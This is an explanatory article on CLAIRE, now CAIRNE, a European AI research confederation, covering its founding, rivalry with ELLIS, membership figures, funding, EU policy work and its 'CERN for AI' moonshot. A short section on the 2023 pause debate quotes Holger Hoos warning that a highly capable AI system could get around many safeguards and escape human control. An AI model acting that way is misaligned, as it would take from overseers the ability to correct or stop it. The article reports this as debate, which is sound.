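# CLAIRE (now CAIRNE): the European AI research confederation and its campaign for a "CERN for AI"

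## What the confederation is: founding, members, money and name

The Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe is a non-profit association of university groups, research institutes and some companies. It started in June 2018 under the acronym CLAIRE and now uses CAIRNE. Its best-known demand is a "CERN for AI", a large public research centre for Europe modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve states founded by treaty in 1954.

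CAIRNE has no research staff of its own and sells no AI products or services. It describes its work as speaking for its members in the media and at events, bringing together groups from different countries, and joining bids for money from Horizon, the EU's research programme. When it has organised technical work, researchers at member laboratories have done it. More than 150 of them volunteered for a COVID-19 task force in spring 2020, according to CLAIRE's *Updates*, a log of the association's activities from 2018 to 2021. Much of its other work is persuasion, through open letters, replies to consultations and meetings with politicians. In autumn 2019, for example, its founders presented their plans to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and to Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission.

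### The launch in 2018

CLAIRE's *About* credits three documents from April 2018 with prompting or inspiring the confederation. On 10 April, 25 European countries signed a declaration that they would strengthen AI research and work together on it. On 25 April, the Commission published its first AI strategy, which set a target of 20 billion euros of public and private investment by the end of 2020 and 20 billion a year for the next decade (Kelly and Wallace, 2018, *New artificial intelligence lab aims to keep top minds in Europe*). The same month, almost 200 researchers signed an open letter proposing a European laboratory for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. That proposal became ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems.

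Holger Hoos, Morten Irgens and Philipp Slusallek started CLAIRE. Hoos was then professor of machine learning at Leiden University, Irgens was vice-rector of Oslo Metropolitan University, and Slusallek was a scientific director at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They did most of the early work as volunteers, with help from their employers. Hoos has since moved to RWTH Aachen. He and Irgens were still arguing for a central European laboratory in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

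On 18 June 2018 the founders published a vision document. In it they welcomed the Commission's strategy and argued that reaching the strategy's goals would take more focused instruments than the EU then planned. They wanted a network of laboratories across Europe, with regional centres of excellence within it, and a central facility, the Hub, where visiting researchers would work for limited periods.

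Accounts differ on how many people signed at the start. The confederation counts 600 "senior researchers and key stakeholders", while others count just over 550 AI experts, perhaps only because they leave out signatories from outside research. In its second-anniversary update, CLAIRE reported 1,680 supporters "on the day CLAIRE launched". That figure probably includes people who signed online afterwards, since a year earlier CLAIRE had reported 600 at the launch and more than 1,000 "shortly thereafter". The first signatories came from 20 European countries, according to the launch release that DFKI carried.

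For its first six months, CLAIRE was more a petition with a website than a confederation. In September 2018 the founders held a symposium in Brussels for 100 invited researchers, officials and people from industry. They did not open the network to laboratories until December, when 117 groups from 19 countries joined within a week.

### CLAIRE and ELLIS

ELLIS took shape at a meeting in Montreal in December 2018. Its open letter came before CLAIRE's vision document, and CLAIRE's founders presented their plan as an expansion of the ELLIS plan. The two plans differed in scope, in who could join, and in what would be built.

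ELLIS concentrates on machine learning, while CLAIRE wanted money for every branch of AI, and especially for combining machine learning with automated reasoning, in which programs derive conclusions by explicit logical steps. CLAIRE's *FAQ* answers "Absolutely not" to the question of whether AI is nowadays just machine learning, and gives the example that automated reasoning helps engineers design reliable chips, including those that run machine learning. In CLAIRE's *Quotes*, Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven compared a narrow focus on deep learning to expecting the invention of rubber tyres to improve engines. The argument was partly about science and partly about who would get funded, since many of CLAIRE's early backers had made their careers in branches of AI that the machine-learning boom had overshadowed.

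CLAIRE has much looser membership requirements than ELLIS. A non-profit laboratory can apply if it does AI research, publishes regularly and has a website. Anybody can sign the vision document, including people with no expertise in AI and people who live outside Europe. ELLIS's *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*, by contrast, called for an institution "involving the very best European academics". The ELLIS network now has more than 2,000 members, including 560 fellows and scholars, according to ELLIS's *Strengthening Europe's Leadership in AI through Research Excellence*.

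The most consequential disagreement between CLAIRE and ELLIS was over whether European AI research should have a central site. ELLIS modelled itself on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which then had six sites in different countries, and it works through local "units". It is still adding them, and Ireland joined in October 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Ireland joins European network of AI research labs*). CLAIRE wanted both a network and a central site. When the Commission suggested a central "lighthouse" for AI research in February 2020, the two bodies disagreed in Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020). Nuria Oliver, an ELLIS board member, said ELLIS preferred a distributed network, and its scientific coordinator, Daniela Diaconu, doubted that a single organisation could meet so many different needs. Hoos replied that to compete with companies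 like Google "sometimes you just have to get the right people together".

CLAIRE and ELLIS still cooperated early on. Nine days after CLAIRE's launch, its founders announced an agreement with supporters of ELLIS to press jointly for shared computing power "at Google scale". An October article in I/O Magazine (2018) described the two as endorsing each other's proposals and coordinating their efforts. Arnold Smeulders of the University of Amsterdam, who would soon negotiate for ELLIS, gave CLAIRE a statement of support calling for strengthening European AI through both.

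CLAIRE invited ELLIS to bid together in an EU call for proposals known as ICT-48-2020, but the attempt failed in 2019. The Commission planned to fund several networks of excellence, projects that link research groups around a shared agenda, and another project to coordinate them. Members asked what had happened, and that December CLAIRE published a long account based on notes and e-mails.

By this account, the ELLIS board replied in July that it would concentrate on its own bid and explore a merger in parallel. Smeulders and Sami Kaski then negotiated for ELLIS, and Hoos and Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University for CLAIRE. ELLIS proposed a merged network with equal representation. CLAIRE was willing, provided that the bid gave a prominent place to human-centred, trustworthy AI (roughly, AI that complements people and that they have good reason to rely on) and that Heintz coordinated it,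 unless the two bodies could share the role. EU rules require a single coordinating institution, and ELLIS would not accept Linköping, even though the university had supporters of both organisations. ELLIS next suggested an arrangement the negotiators called "room in your house", in which it would control one work package, with a sizeable budget, inside CLAIRE's bid. CLAIRE accepted on 14 September, but ELLIS withdrew the offer five days later. Much later, ELLIS explained that the plan had depended on similar arrangements in other consortia, which it had been unable to get.

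This account comes from one side, and its dates and offers are easier to trust than its reading of motives. CLAIRE's negotiators came away thinking that ELLIS saw human-centred AI as an obstacle, but according to the same account, ELLIS had taken up the theme by the end of the year. Although the talks failed, the Commission funded both CLAIRE's bid, TAILOR, and the ELLIS-led bid, ELISE. Twelve of ELISE's 23 partners were members of CLAIRE's network.

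By September 2020 the two organisations were signing letters together again, this time against cuts to the EU research budget. A year later they shared the newspaper WELT's German AI Prize, worth 100,000 euros. In Leiden University's *CLAIRE wins prestigious Artificial Intelligence prize* (2021), Hoos said he was glad to share it with colleagues from ELLIS, "many of whom are also affiliated with CLAIRE". The two organisations competed to lead particular grants and seriously disagreed about a central site, but they lobbied together on the size of the overall budget. So many researchers belonged to both that the two were not separate camps.

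### Members, signatories and the "world's largest" network

CLAIRE has always published both the number of groups that have joined and the number of people those groups employ. The figures below come from its log, its *Major steps towards realising a bold vision for European Excellence in AI* (2019), and its later descriptions of itself.

| Date | Member groups | Staff of member groups | Countries |
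|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 117 | over 3,000 | 19 |
| March 2019 | over 250 | over 7,500 | not given |
| June 2019 | 284 | over 16,000 | 33 |
| December 2019 | 341 | over 20,000 | not given |
| June 2020 | 375 | over 21,000 | 35 |
| about 2021 | over 430 | over 24,000 | 37 |
| latest, as CAIRNE | over 500 | over 27,000 | 39 |

Membership grew quickly for eighteen months and slowly after that. Between March and June 2019, CLAIRE added about 34 groups and 8,500 staff, or about 250 people per new group. The average across all groups had been 30 until then and has stayed near 55 since. Either a few very large institutes joined that spring or CLAIRE changed how it counted, so staff figures from before and after the jump may not be comparable.

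The 27,000 are employees of member laboratories, including support staff. They have not individually joined or endorsed a position, because a group leader or an institute's management makes that decision for them. A separate and much smaller list records the people who have signed the vision document. It had 3,510 names in June 2020, of whom CLAIRE classed 2,040 as AI experts, and has since passed 4,000.

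In December 2019 CLAIRE began to call itself "the world's largest AI research network", and a release that DFKI carried two months later repeated the claim. CLAIRE offered no ranking of other networks to support it, but it may well be true if size means the number of affiliated laboratories or of people who work in them. ELLIS, the obvious European comparison, is far smaller by that measure, but the comparison is a poor one because ELLIS counts selected individuals while CLAIRE counts everyone its member laboratories employ. CLAIRE does not direct or pay for its members' research. Their combined AI budgets came to more than 400 million euros a year in 2020, but they already had that money before they joined.

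Another of its regular claims, that its supporters "represent the vast majority of Europe's AI community", is weaker. In June 2020 member laboratories had about ten employees for every expert signatory, and some of those signatories worked elsewhere. The claim can only be about institutions, where the backing is broad. The European and American associations of AI researchers support CLAIRE, as do more than 30 scientific societies and the European Space Agency.

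Nine governments have also sent letters of support. Italy wrote first, in November 2018, and Belgium, Czechia, Slovakia, Luxembourg, Spain, Finland, Greece and the Netherlands followed between February and October 2019. CLAIRE valued these letters highly because part of its plan would need national money. At the end of 2019 it expected two more within weeks, but CAIRNE still gives the total as nine. Neither Germany nor France is on the list. However, DFKI and the German state of Saarland have both supported the association with money or staff time, and France's coordinator for AI research praised it in 2018.

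### Legal form, offices and money

Until 2020 CLAIRE was not a legal entity, which made it awkward to accept donations or run offices. On 31 January of that year it became an international non-profit association under Belgian law (AISBL, from the French initials), a form common among bodies that deal with the Commission. A royal decree recognised it in May. CLAIRE's extended core team, which included Heintz and others besides the founders, chose a simple temporary structure so that it could be set up quickly. The three founders made up the board of directors, with Hoos as chair. An international advisory board of eight, formed in December 2019, included Frédérick Bordry, CERN's director for accelerators, and Robert-Jan Smits, a former head of the Commission's research department.

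CLAIRE opened its headquarters in The Hague in December 2019. It also has offices in Saarbrücken, Prague, Rome, Brussels, Oslo, Paris and Zürich. A planned Cork office does not appear in later lists. In June 2020 the whole organisation had only 15 support staff, in seven places. Local institutions cover much of the cost. CIIRC, an institute of the Czech Technical University, hosts the Prague office.

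CLAIRE valued the support it received between June 2018 and December 2020 at 1.58 million euros. The yearly amount rose from 162,000 euros in 2018 to more than 800,000 in 2020. CLAIRE published these figures in mid-2020, so the 2020 amount was partly a forecast. The sponsors included the founders' employers (Leiden University, DFKI and Oslo Metropolitan University), other universities, the European Space Agency, the city of The Hague and the Dutch interior ministry, which paid a substantial part of the cost of the headquarters. A CLAIRE project sheet gives a later total of 2,733,450.56 euros for 2018 to 2021 and describes it as mainly donated working hours. If the two totals count the same things, CLAIRE received about 1.15 million euros in support in 2021.

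The larger total averages less than 700,000 euros a year over the four years, under 0.2 per cent of what the member laboratories were spending on AI. Most of it was in kind rather than in cash. The confederation can write position papers and hold workshops on this budget, but it could not even start building the centre it campaigns for. Its whole plan depends on funding from governments and the Commission.

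### The EU networks and Adra

The largest sums associated with CLAIRE are for projects in which its members take part. In March 2020 the Commission allotted 50 million euros to the five winners of the ICT-48-2020 call, as seed money ahead of larger investments. CLAIRE members coordinated four of the five: the research networks TAILOR, Humane-AI-Net and AI4Media, and VISION, which was to coordinate all the networks. CLAIRE called the result a "resounding success". Its network by then included some 350 groups, among them many of Europe's biggest AI institutes, so many of the winners were likely to be members. TAILOR and VISION are better evidence of what the association itself could do, because it had organised both bids.

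TAILOR worked on trustworthy AI by combining learning, optimisation and reasoning, an approach CLAIRE had argued for since 2018. Heintz coordinated the project, which brought together 54 research centres from 20 countries. It planned a research roadmap, five basic research programmes, a fund to bring in outsiders, and exchanges that included joint supervision of doctoral students. Its first workshop, in September 2020, had 36 presentations over two days. VISION's task was to coordinate the four networks. From 2021 CLAIRE and the new networks also planned joint workshops where companies and researchers would compare industry's needs with what AI could do. Both projects had ways to involve laboratories outside the consortia that won the call, which mattered to CLAIRE because most of its members received no funding from it.

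The AI, Data and Robotics Association, or Adra, represents researchers and industry in a partnership with the Commission that steers research funding towards uses in business and public life. The Commission had first worked on the idea with two existing industry partnerships. CLAIRE pressed for a seat, arguing that neither represented the core of AI research, and got one. In September 2020 CLAIRE, ELLIS, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, the Big Data Value Association and euRobotics published a joint research agenda for the partnership, with CLAIRE contributing to the chapter on AI. The same five associations founded Adra in May 2021, and Irgens became a vice-president.

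A month later Adra and the Commission signed a memorandum for 2.6 billion euros of investment up to 2030, half of it public money from Horizon Europe and half from private sources. The plan covers the whole field, and none of the money is income for CLAIRE. The association gained a say in how the Commission sets its priorities, which is probably more useful than a grant to a lobbying body that runs on donated hours.

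### From CLAIRE to CAIRNE

According to CAIRNE, the association had used the acronym "CLAIRE" for five years without dispute. It then learned that somebody held a trademark on the name, and it faced a legal challenge. On its lawyers' advice, it switched to CAIRNE, pronounced "kern". Its full legal name, membership and aims did not change.

The announcement is undated and does not name the trademark's owner. The name most likely changed during 2024. The earliest likely time for the dispute is mid-2023, five years after the launch, but the old acronym outlasted that date. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, still used "CLAIRE" in a paper published after March 2024. The association's LinkedIn page used the name CAIRNE by about December 2024, the month when course proposals for a 2025 summer school were due. The acronym on a web page does not reliably show the page's age, because some partners have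 since put the new one into old texts. DFKI's *CAIRNE*, for example, uses it even for the 2018 launch.

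## Human-centred and trustworthy AI: the idea and its use in EU policy

The association has campaigned, first as CLAIRE and now as CAIRNE, for AI that is "human-centred" and "trustworthy". Its papers usually use the two words together, but an AI system can be one without being the other.

### What the two terms mean

CLAIRE's mid-2023 statement *AI made in Europe* defines human-centred AI as AI "designed to augment rather than replace human intelligence". The longer definition in CLAIRE's FAQ also requires it to rest on human values and fundamental rights, to be transparent, explainable and fair, and to come from developers who have considered the disruption it could cause.

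For "trustworthy", CLAIRE refers to the requirements that the EU has adopted. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published them in April 2019, in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. There are seven:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about the system, and somebody can supervise it and step in.
- Technical robustness and safety: it works accurately and reliably, resists attack and has a fallback if something fails.
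- Privacy and data governance: its operators protect personal data and control the quality of the data and access to it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI, and experts can trace and explain its results.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone who needs it.
- Societal and environmental well-being: its developers take account of effects on society, democracy and the environment.
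- Accountability: auditors can examine it, and people whom it harms can get redress.

Human oversight is one of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI, so the two ideas overlap, but a hospital could meet those requirements with a system that isn't human-centred. Suppose it buys a program that decides which patients get intensive-care beds. The program predicts survival more accurately than the doctors do, works equally well for different groups of patients, and records the reasons for its decisions. A senior doctor monitors the results and can switch it off, and families can appeal. The hospital could argue that this meets all seven requirements, because the expert group accepted supervision of a system's overall operation without requiring a person to approve every decision. The program would still not meet CLAIRE's short definition of human-centred AI, because it has replaced the doctors'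 judgement about individual patients.

Now suppose the program only advises and the doctors decide, but its maker cannot explain the advice, and the advice is worse for women than for men. The program meets the short definition because it augments the doctors, but it is not trustworthy. It would also fail the longer definition in the FAQ, which includes much of what the EU means by "trustworthy".

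Jessica Heesen, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, has criticised the term "human-centred AI". In Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), the transcript of a December press briefing, she objected to the assumption that orienting a technology towards humans makes it good. She pointed out that making a lot of money is a human value and that right-wing populists have human values too. Hoos, who was also on the panel, agreed that the right question is whose values count. CLAIRE's longer definition partly answers this by referring to fundamental rights, which are written down in law, but its short definition doesn't refer to them.

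CLAIRE's main technical idea for making AI trustworthy is to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, which is the subject of the TAILOR network. In the Humboldt Foundation's 2023 interview *Europe must invest in AI*, Hoos gave the example of AI-written code, which may contain errors that make it insecure, and said he wanted public authorities to take responsibility for the safety of AI products. Automated reasoning can show that a program does what its specification requires. This helps with robustness, but it cannot show whether the specification was fair or who should be liable for a mistake.

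### Extreme risks and the 2023 calls for a pause

Neither term is about AI safety in the sense of preventing a catastrophe or a loss of human control. The expert group's safety requirement deals mostly with errors, breakdowns and attacks. People who worry about loss of control ask whether anyone could correct or stop a system far more capable than its makers. A system that nobody can switch off would certainly fail the oversight requirement, but the fact that a hospital program passes today is no evidence of how its successors would behave if they were much more capable. AI that augments people instead of replacing them can also be dangerous, for example if it helps a biologist to design a pathogen.

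In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the letter did not call for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on sale.

Hoos signed the letter. In his interview with the Humboldt Foundation, speaking as one of its professors and not for CLAIRE, he said that researchers should use the pause to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out what regulation they needed. He thought a longer pause was unrealistic. He cared most that the letter had started a public debate about whether to let the technology "run wild".

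Other academics thought that a pause would not work. Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich told TUM (2023) that probably nobody knew how to make extremely powerful systems reliably honest and harmless, but that a pause would not help because nobody could enforce it worldwide or put the necessary rules in place within six months. He also thought that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks, distracted from the products then reaching the market. In ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich doubted that a pause could survive the commercial and strategic interests behind AI, and said it was hard to define what to restrict without distorting competition.

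By December 2023 Hoos had gone further, saying at Science Media Center Germany's briefing that research aimed at creating AGI should be banned, though he thought AGI was still a long way off. He argued that society was not remotely ready to handle it responsibly, and that it would make inequality much worse and take away the work that gives many people their sense of purpose. He also saw no technical reason for progress to stop at the human level. Beyond that point he would worry a great deal about loss of control, because an intelligent system can get around many safeguards. He compared the risk to an asteroid strike, which people should take seriously before they spot the asteroid.

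Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt replied that the public had begun to discuss AGI as though it were as important as climate change. He feared this was partly a smokescreen and preferred to work on the problems of existing AI. Hoos conceded much of this. He was more worried about the use of generative AI to manipulate the 2024 elections, and did not want AGI to dominate public debate. He still thought some researchers should study the risks of AGI, as some astronomers study asteroids.

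Hoos's model for a ban was Germany's treatment of human cloning. A scientist who worked on cloning humans there would get no public funding or job at a public institution, and probably no job at a biotechnology company either. This does not fully answer the objection about enforcement. Hoos complained at the same briefing that a few global companies were doing more and more of the leading research behind closed doors, and a German or even a European ban would not reach most of them.

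AI has also advanced since that discussion. One of Hoos's reasons for thinking AGI distant was that ChatGPT's logical reasoning was very limited. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an AI model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result weakens the grounds for the 2023 panel's confidence that there was plenty of time, but not Hoos's argument for preparing early, which never depended on AGI being close.

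These were Hoos's personal views. CLAIRE does not appear to have taken a formal position on the pause or on extreme risk, and neither Slusallek nor Irgens seems to have spoken publicly about either. In its mid-2023 statement, which Hoos and Irgens prepared, CLAIRE mentioned neither subject and called for fast, large-scale investment in European AI. The calls for a pause and for investment conflict less than they seem to, because CLAIRE said in the same statement that Europe had no computing infrastructure on the scale that leading generative models require. A pause on models beyond GPT-4 would therefore have held back American companies and hardly any European ones.

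### The COVID-19 task force

CLAIRE had a chance to put its ideas into practice in spring 2020. On 20 March it called for volunteers to help fight the pandemic, and by the end of the month 150 AI researchers had joined. *The CLAIRE COVID-19 initiative* (Bontempi, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2021) is the participants' own account of what followed. Its authors include Hoos and the leaders of all seven research groups.

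A small task force coordinated the work and tried to connect the volunteers with hospitals and governments. It offered 11 topics, and seven attracted a leader and enough people. The group sizes add up to more than 150 because volunteers could choose several topics, and the paper has two different figures for two of the groups.

| Group | Volunteers | Task | Progress by the time of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
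| Epidemic modelling | 10 | Compare ways of slowing the spread | Work under way |
| Mobility and monitoring | 36 | Forecast demand for care from reported symptoms and people's movements | First models still to come |
| Bioinformatics | 25 or 35 | Study the virus and find existing drugs that might treat it | Public dataset released |
| Image analysis | 47 or 48 | Diagnose the disease from CT scans and X-rays | Review paper in preparation |
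| Social dynamics | 8 | Track misinformation on social media | Online observatory running |
| Robotics | 5 | Find uses for robots, such as disinfection | Catalogue of needs and offers |
| Scheduling | 30 | Plan hospital staff and operating rooms | Work with a hospital in Genoa under way |

The volunteers also catalogued 129 resources, including 30 datasets and 21 open funding calls. Their most substantial product was the bioinformatics dataset, finished within two months. It linked information about genes, drugs, human proteins and the virus's interactions with those proteins in a single network, so that researchers could look for existing drugs that act on the relevant proteins. Bontempi and colleagues called it the world's first comprehensive collection of its kind.

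The image-analysis group's plan was closer to a test of trustworthiness. Researchers had rushed out many programs for spotting COVID-19 in scans, and the group wanted to run the main public ones on the same data to distinguish sound science from hype. This needed a lot of computing power, so the group was finalising an agreement with CINECA, Italy's national supercomputing centre.

Later that year, AIhub's *The CLAIRE COVID-19 initiative* (2020) listed the results, including tools for diagnosis from CT scans and a partnership with two Italian associations to give CLAIRE's members access to high-performance computing. It also counted the misinformation observatory as a result, although the group's leader had developed it at his own institute. In AIhub's *CLAIRE COVID-19 initiative video series* (2021), Emanuela Girardi, one of the coordinators, described plans for a second phase on Europe's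 vaccination programme and a wider European initiative on AI in health.

Bontempi and colleagues described what went wrong. Doctors and officials were too busy with the pandemic to advise the volunteers, so the groups had to decide for themselves which problems mattered. Groups that stayed close to what they already knew produced results fastest. Health data followed no common standard and little of it was open, which made it hard to build large datasets while respecting privacy. Many hospitals lacked the software and computing power to run advanced AI. Organising up to 47 people remotely took a lot of effort, and the groups often used the simplest tools because some members did not know better ones.

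Most of the paper's seven recommendations follow from these problems. The paper called for crisis planners to take volunteers into account, and for researchers to settle questions of ethics and data at the start. It also called for a European system for sharing medical data, permanent links between hospitals and AI researchers, and better use of the software industry's collaboration tools. It recommended a very large European hub for AI, noting that big institutes such as Germany's Robert Koch Institute had quickly redeployed their experts and given governments a single point of contact. A hub might have done the same for AI, but it would not have standardised hospital data or given doctors more time.

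The projects fitted the idea of human-centred AI, since nearly all of them were meant to help doctors, planners or scientists. However, the paper contains no example of a hospital or health authority using one of the finished tools to make a decision. The initiative showed that CLAIRE could mobilise experts within days, but it did not test whether the AI they built helped people make better decisions.

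### The White Paper of 2020

The Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020. The next day, CLAIRE said the plan "adopts all key parts" of its 2018 vision, in a press release that DFKI published as *CLAIRE, the world’s largest network for artificial intelligence research*.

The main headings match. According to the release, the Commission now endorsed support for all branches of AI, a human-centred focus, a network of research centres and a central hub. The hub would be a "lighthouse center of AI research and innovation" that would attract talent from around the world. Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology, one of CLAIRE's ethics experts, also welcomed the Commission's "risk-based" approach to regulation, which means stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. Irgens was less satisfied and asked for more short-term action.

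The Commission did not necessarily take these ideas from CLAIRE, because its own expert group had published the requirements for trustworthy AI ten months earlier. CLAIRE is more likely to have influenced the lighthouse centre, because its founders had presented their plans to Vestager the previous autumn.

CLAIRE's formal response that June suggests that "all key parts" was also an exaggeration. In AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020), Hoos called the White Paper a "compelling blueprint" but said important details still needed filling in. CLAIRE asked the Commission to give the lighthouse centre large-scale data and computing infrastructure, and to avoid permanently drawing researchers away from their home institutions. Both were central features of the Hub in the 2018 vision, so the requests suggest that the Commission had not yet adopted them.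 CLAIRE also wanted politically neutral criteria for choosing the site.

CLAIRE also wanted rapid investment in basic research to accompany any new regulation, and standards, audits and certification to build ethics into AI from the design stage. It asked for a different definition of AI, based on behaviour that people would consider intelligent in a human, and warned that an unusual definition could cause both funding and regulation to miss their targets. The definition mattered to CLAIRE's members because it could decide whose research got money and whose software faced extra rules.

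### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. CLAIRE thought the intention was good but that the draft would miss its intended benefits and create "downsides of serious concern". Its feedback covered five major issues and 12 specific concerns, and made 14 recommendations. CLAIRE's public summary does not list them, but CLAIRE wrote there that the feedback built on its White Paper response, so the definition of AI was probably among the issues. CLAIRE also thought that the Commission's accompanying plan for coordinating national AI policies had too little funding to make Europe a leader. CLAIRE's response to the draft Act was one of 304 that the Commission received by the August deadline, according to JD Supra.

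Two years later, in its mid-2023 statement, CLAIRE was less critical of the Act, which it expected to succeed "at least to some measure" in protecting people from harmful uses of AI. It was more critical of EU investment in AI, which it said had "mostly failed".

By then the EU institutions were arguing over how the Act should treat general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. CLAIRE does not seem to have taken a formal position on this. In the same statement, it said that existing generative systems failed the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI, without specifying which ones, and that November it promised trustworthy alternatives in its moonshot proposal. Hoos, again speaking as a professor and not for CLAIRE, was more specific at the Science Media Center Germany briefing. He argued that companies should not be able to satisfy the public just by releasing their models, because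 outsiders would still not know what data the companies had used or how the models would behave in a crisis. He wanted the whole process of making them to be transparent.

The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first bans began to apply in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. For high-risk systems, the Act turns several of the expert group's requirements into legal duties, including human oversight, accuracy and good data management. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

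It is unclear whether CAIRNE supported the delay. Its *A European Vision for AI*, as reproduced on another website, calls for clear rules that encourage ethical AI "while maintaining competitiveness", which both supporters and opponents of the delay could agree with.

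## The case for a CERN for AI, premise by premise

The confederation's plan for a CERN for AI has had two main versions. In 2018 its founders proposed the Hub. In November 2023 the association and euRobotics, which represents about 250 organisations in European robotics, proposed a far more expensive version with a definite goal and a deadline.

### The Hub and the moonshot

CAIRNE's founders wanted the Hub to have a large computing centre, a store of datasets, robotics laboratories, and sites for testing self-driving vehicles, farming technology and automated experiments. Only support staff, such as programmers and technicians, would work there permanently. They gave the example of Dagstuhl, a centre in Germany where computer scientists meet for short stays. Scientists at the regional centres of excellence could also hold second posts and spend part of their time at the Hub.

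In an early summary of the plan, CLAIRE said that a Hub without its own scientists would not drain talent from the member laboratories, and that visitors would take home what they had learned. The laboratories would carry out large joint projects, which the Hub would coordinate and supply with "Google-scale" computing. The founders acknowledged that AI depends less on a single experimental facility than particle physics does, so they called their plan a "distributed" CERN for AI, with closer links to industry than CERN has.

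CLAIRE and euRobotics' *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set the goal of giving Europe's citizens, companies and public bodies trustworthy European alternatives to foreign generative AI by the end of the decade. A CERN for AI would organise the work.

| | The Hub (2018) | The moonshot (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research in every branch of AI | European alternatives to foreign generative AI |
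| Deadline | None | End of the decade |
| Cost | About ten times an EU "FET Flagship" project, or roughly 10 billion euros, over at least ten years | About 100 billion euros, 2024 to 2029 |
| Who pays | EU, national governments and industry | EU member states and associated countries, including the UK |
| Researchers | Visitors for limited periods | People on fixed-term stays |

The plan for a central site changed less than the site's purpose. A research facility can succeed without producing any particular product, but the moonshot would fail unless it produced systems Europeans could use instead of American ones.

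That goal also calls for longer stays. In Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence* (2024), Hoos said the project would need people "100% dedicated to this" for at least a few years, without teaching or other research. He wanted an open-source model that combined language, pictures and video with logical reasoning, trained on a smaller but better dataset than its American rivals used. His example was DeepL, a German company that he said competes with Google Translate because its data are better.

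### What 100 billion euros would buy

A budget of 100 billion euros over six years is about 16.7 billion a year. CLAIRE and euRobotics put this at 12 times CERN's budget, 73 per cent of NASA's and roughly 10 per cent of the EU's. Those ratios imply annual budgets of about 1.4 billion euros for CERN, 23 billion for NASA and 167 billion for the EU, all about right for 2023. The EU comparison only illustrates the scale, because the money would have come from national governments, not the EU budget.

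The proposal lists computing and data infrastructure, testing facilities, expert staff to run them, and a hub for a broad network. It doesn't give an amount for any of these or explain how it reached the total of 100 billion euros. Two months later, Hoos estimated that a public AI system would cost "small billions" of euros, including salaries and new computing infrastructure. Even if he meant as much as 10 billion, 90 billion would remain for everything else. *Building CERN for AI*, a rival plan from the Centre for Future Generations, puts the cost at 30 to 35 billion euros for the first three years and includes private partners. The 100 billion reads more like a statement of how seriously Europe should take AI than a budget.

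In *Why an artificial intelligence moonshot for Europe is a bad idea*, the economist Wim Naudé criticised both the proposal's price and its backers. He pointed out that members of CLAIRE, euRobotics and the European Association for AI would benefit hugely from the money, so they were not disinterested advisers. He saw the proposal as rent-seeking, meaning lobbying for public money, and suspected that its backers liked the word "moonshot" because it excused them from showing that the benefits would exceed the costs.

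He is right that the backers have an interest in the plan, since it would pay for laboratories, computers and jobs in their own field. Their argument may still be right, and AI researchers usually know most about what AI research needs. But their interest is a good reason to want an independent costing, and the proposal contains no cost-benefit analysis. The plan has some support from outside the laboratories. Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS combined it with two other proposals in a single large initiative.

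Naudé's comparison with the Apollo programme is weaker, because the EU budget is a much smaller share of the economy than the American federal budget. He objected that 10 per cent of the EU budget is more than double the 4.4 per cent of the federal budget that went on Apollo. But national governments do most of the spending in the EU, and the EU budget is only about 1 per cent of its economy. The AI moonshot would therefore have cost about 0.1 per cent of the EU's economy a year, compared with roughly 0.8 per cent of the American economy for Apollo when it took 4.4 per cent of the federal budget.

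He also argued that the goal was too vague because "trustworthy AI" has no clear boundary, whereas everyone could see when Apollo had succeeded. He feared a repeat of President Nixon's costly campaign against cancer. CLAIRE and euRobotics thought people could easily assess whether the moonshot was complete, and they defined "trustworthy" by the EU's seven requirements. However, those requirements don't set a minimum standard, and the proposal doesn't specify how capable the European systems must be, so a safe but weak chatbot might meet the goal as written.

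Naudé also criticised the promise of "major contributions" to dealing with climate change. He cited estimates that a generative AI query uses almost ten times as much energy as a Google search, and that the world's AI data centres would need nearly 7 billion cubic metres of water a year by 2027. These figures are evidence that AI harms the environment, but they do not establish whether its uses in science or industry would save more than they consume. The proposal does not address this either.

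The argument for the centre has five premises:

1. Europe depends on AI built elsewhere.
2. That dependence is harmful.
3. No single European state can match the scale needed.
4. Companies and existing EU programmes will not fill the gap.
5. A central public site will do so better than scattered grants.

### Europe depends on AI built elsewhere

This is the easiest premise to defend. The leading models come from the United States and China, and the EU has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has about 75 per cent. The dependence extends well beyond AI, as Europe imports 80 per cent of its IT infrastructure and technology, according to *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026).

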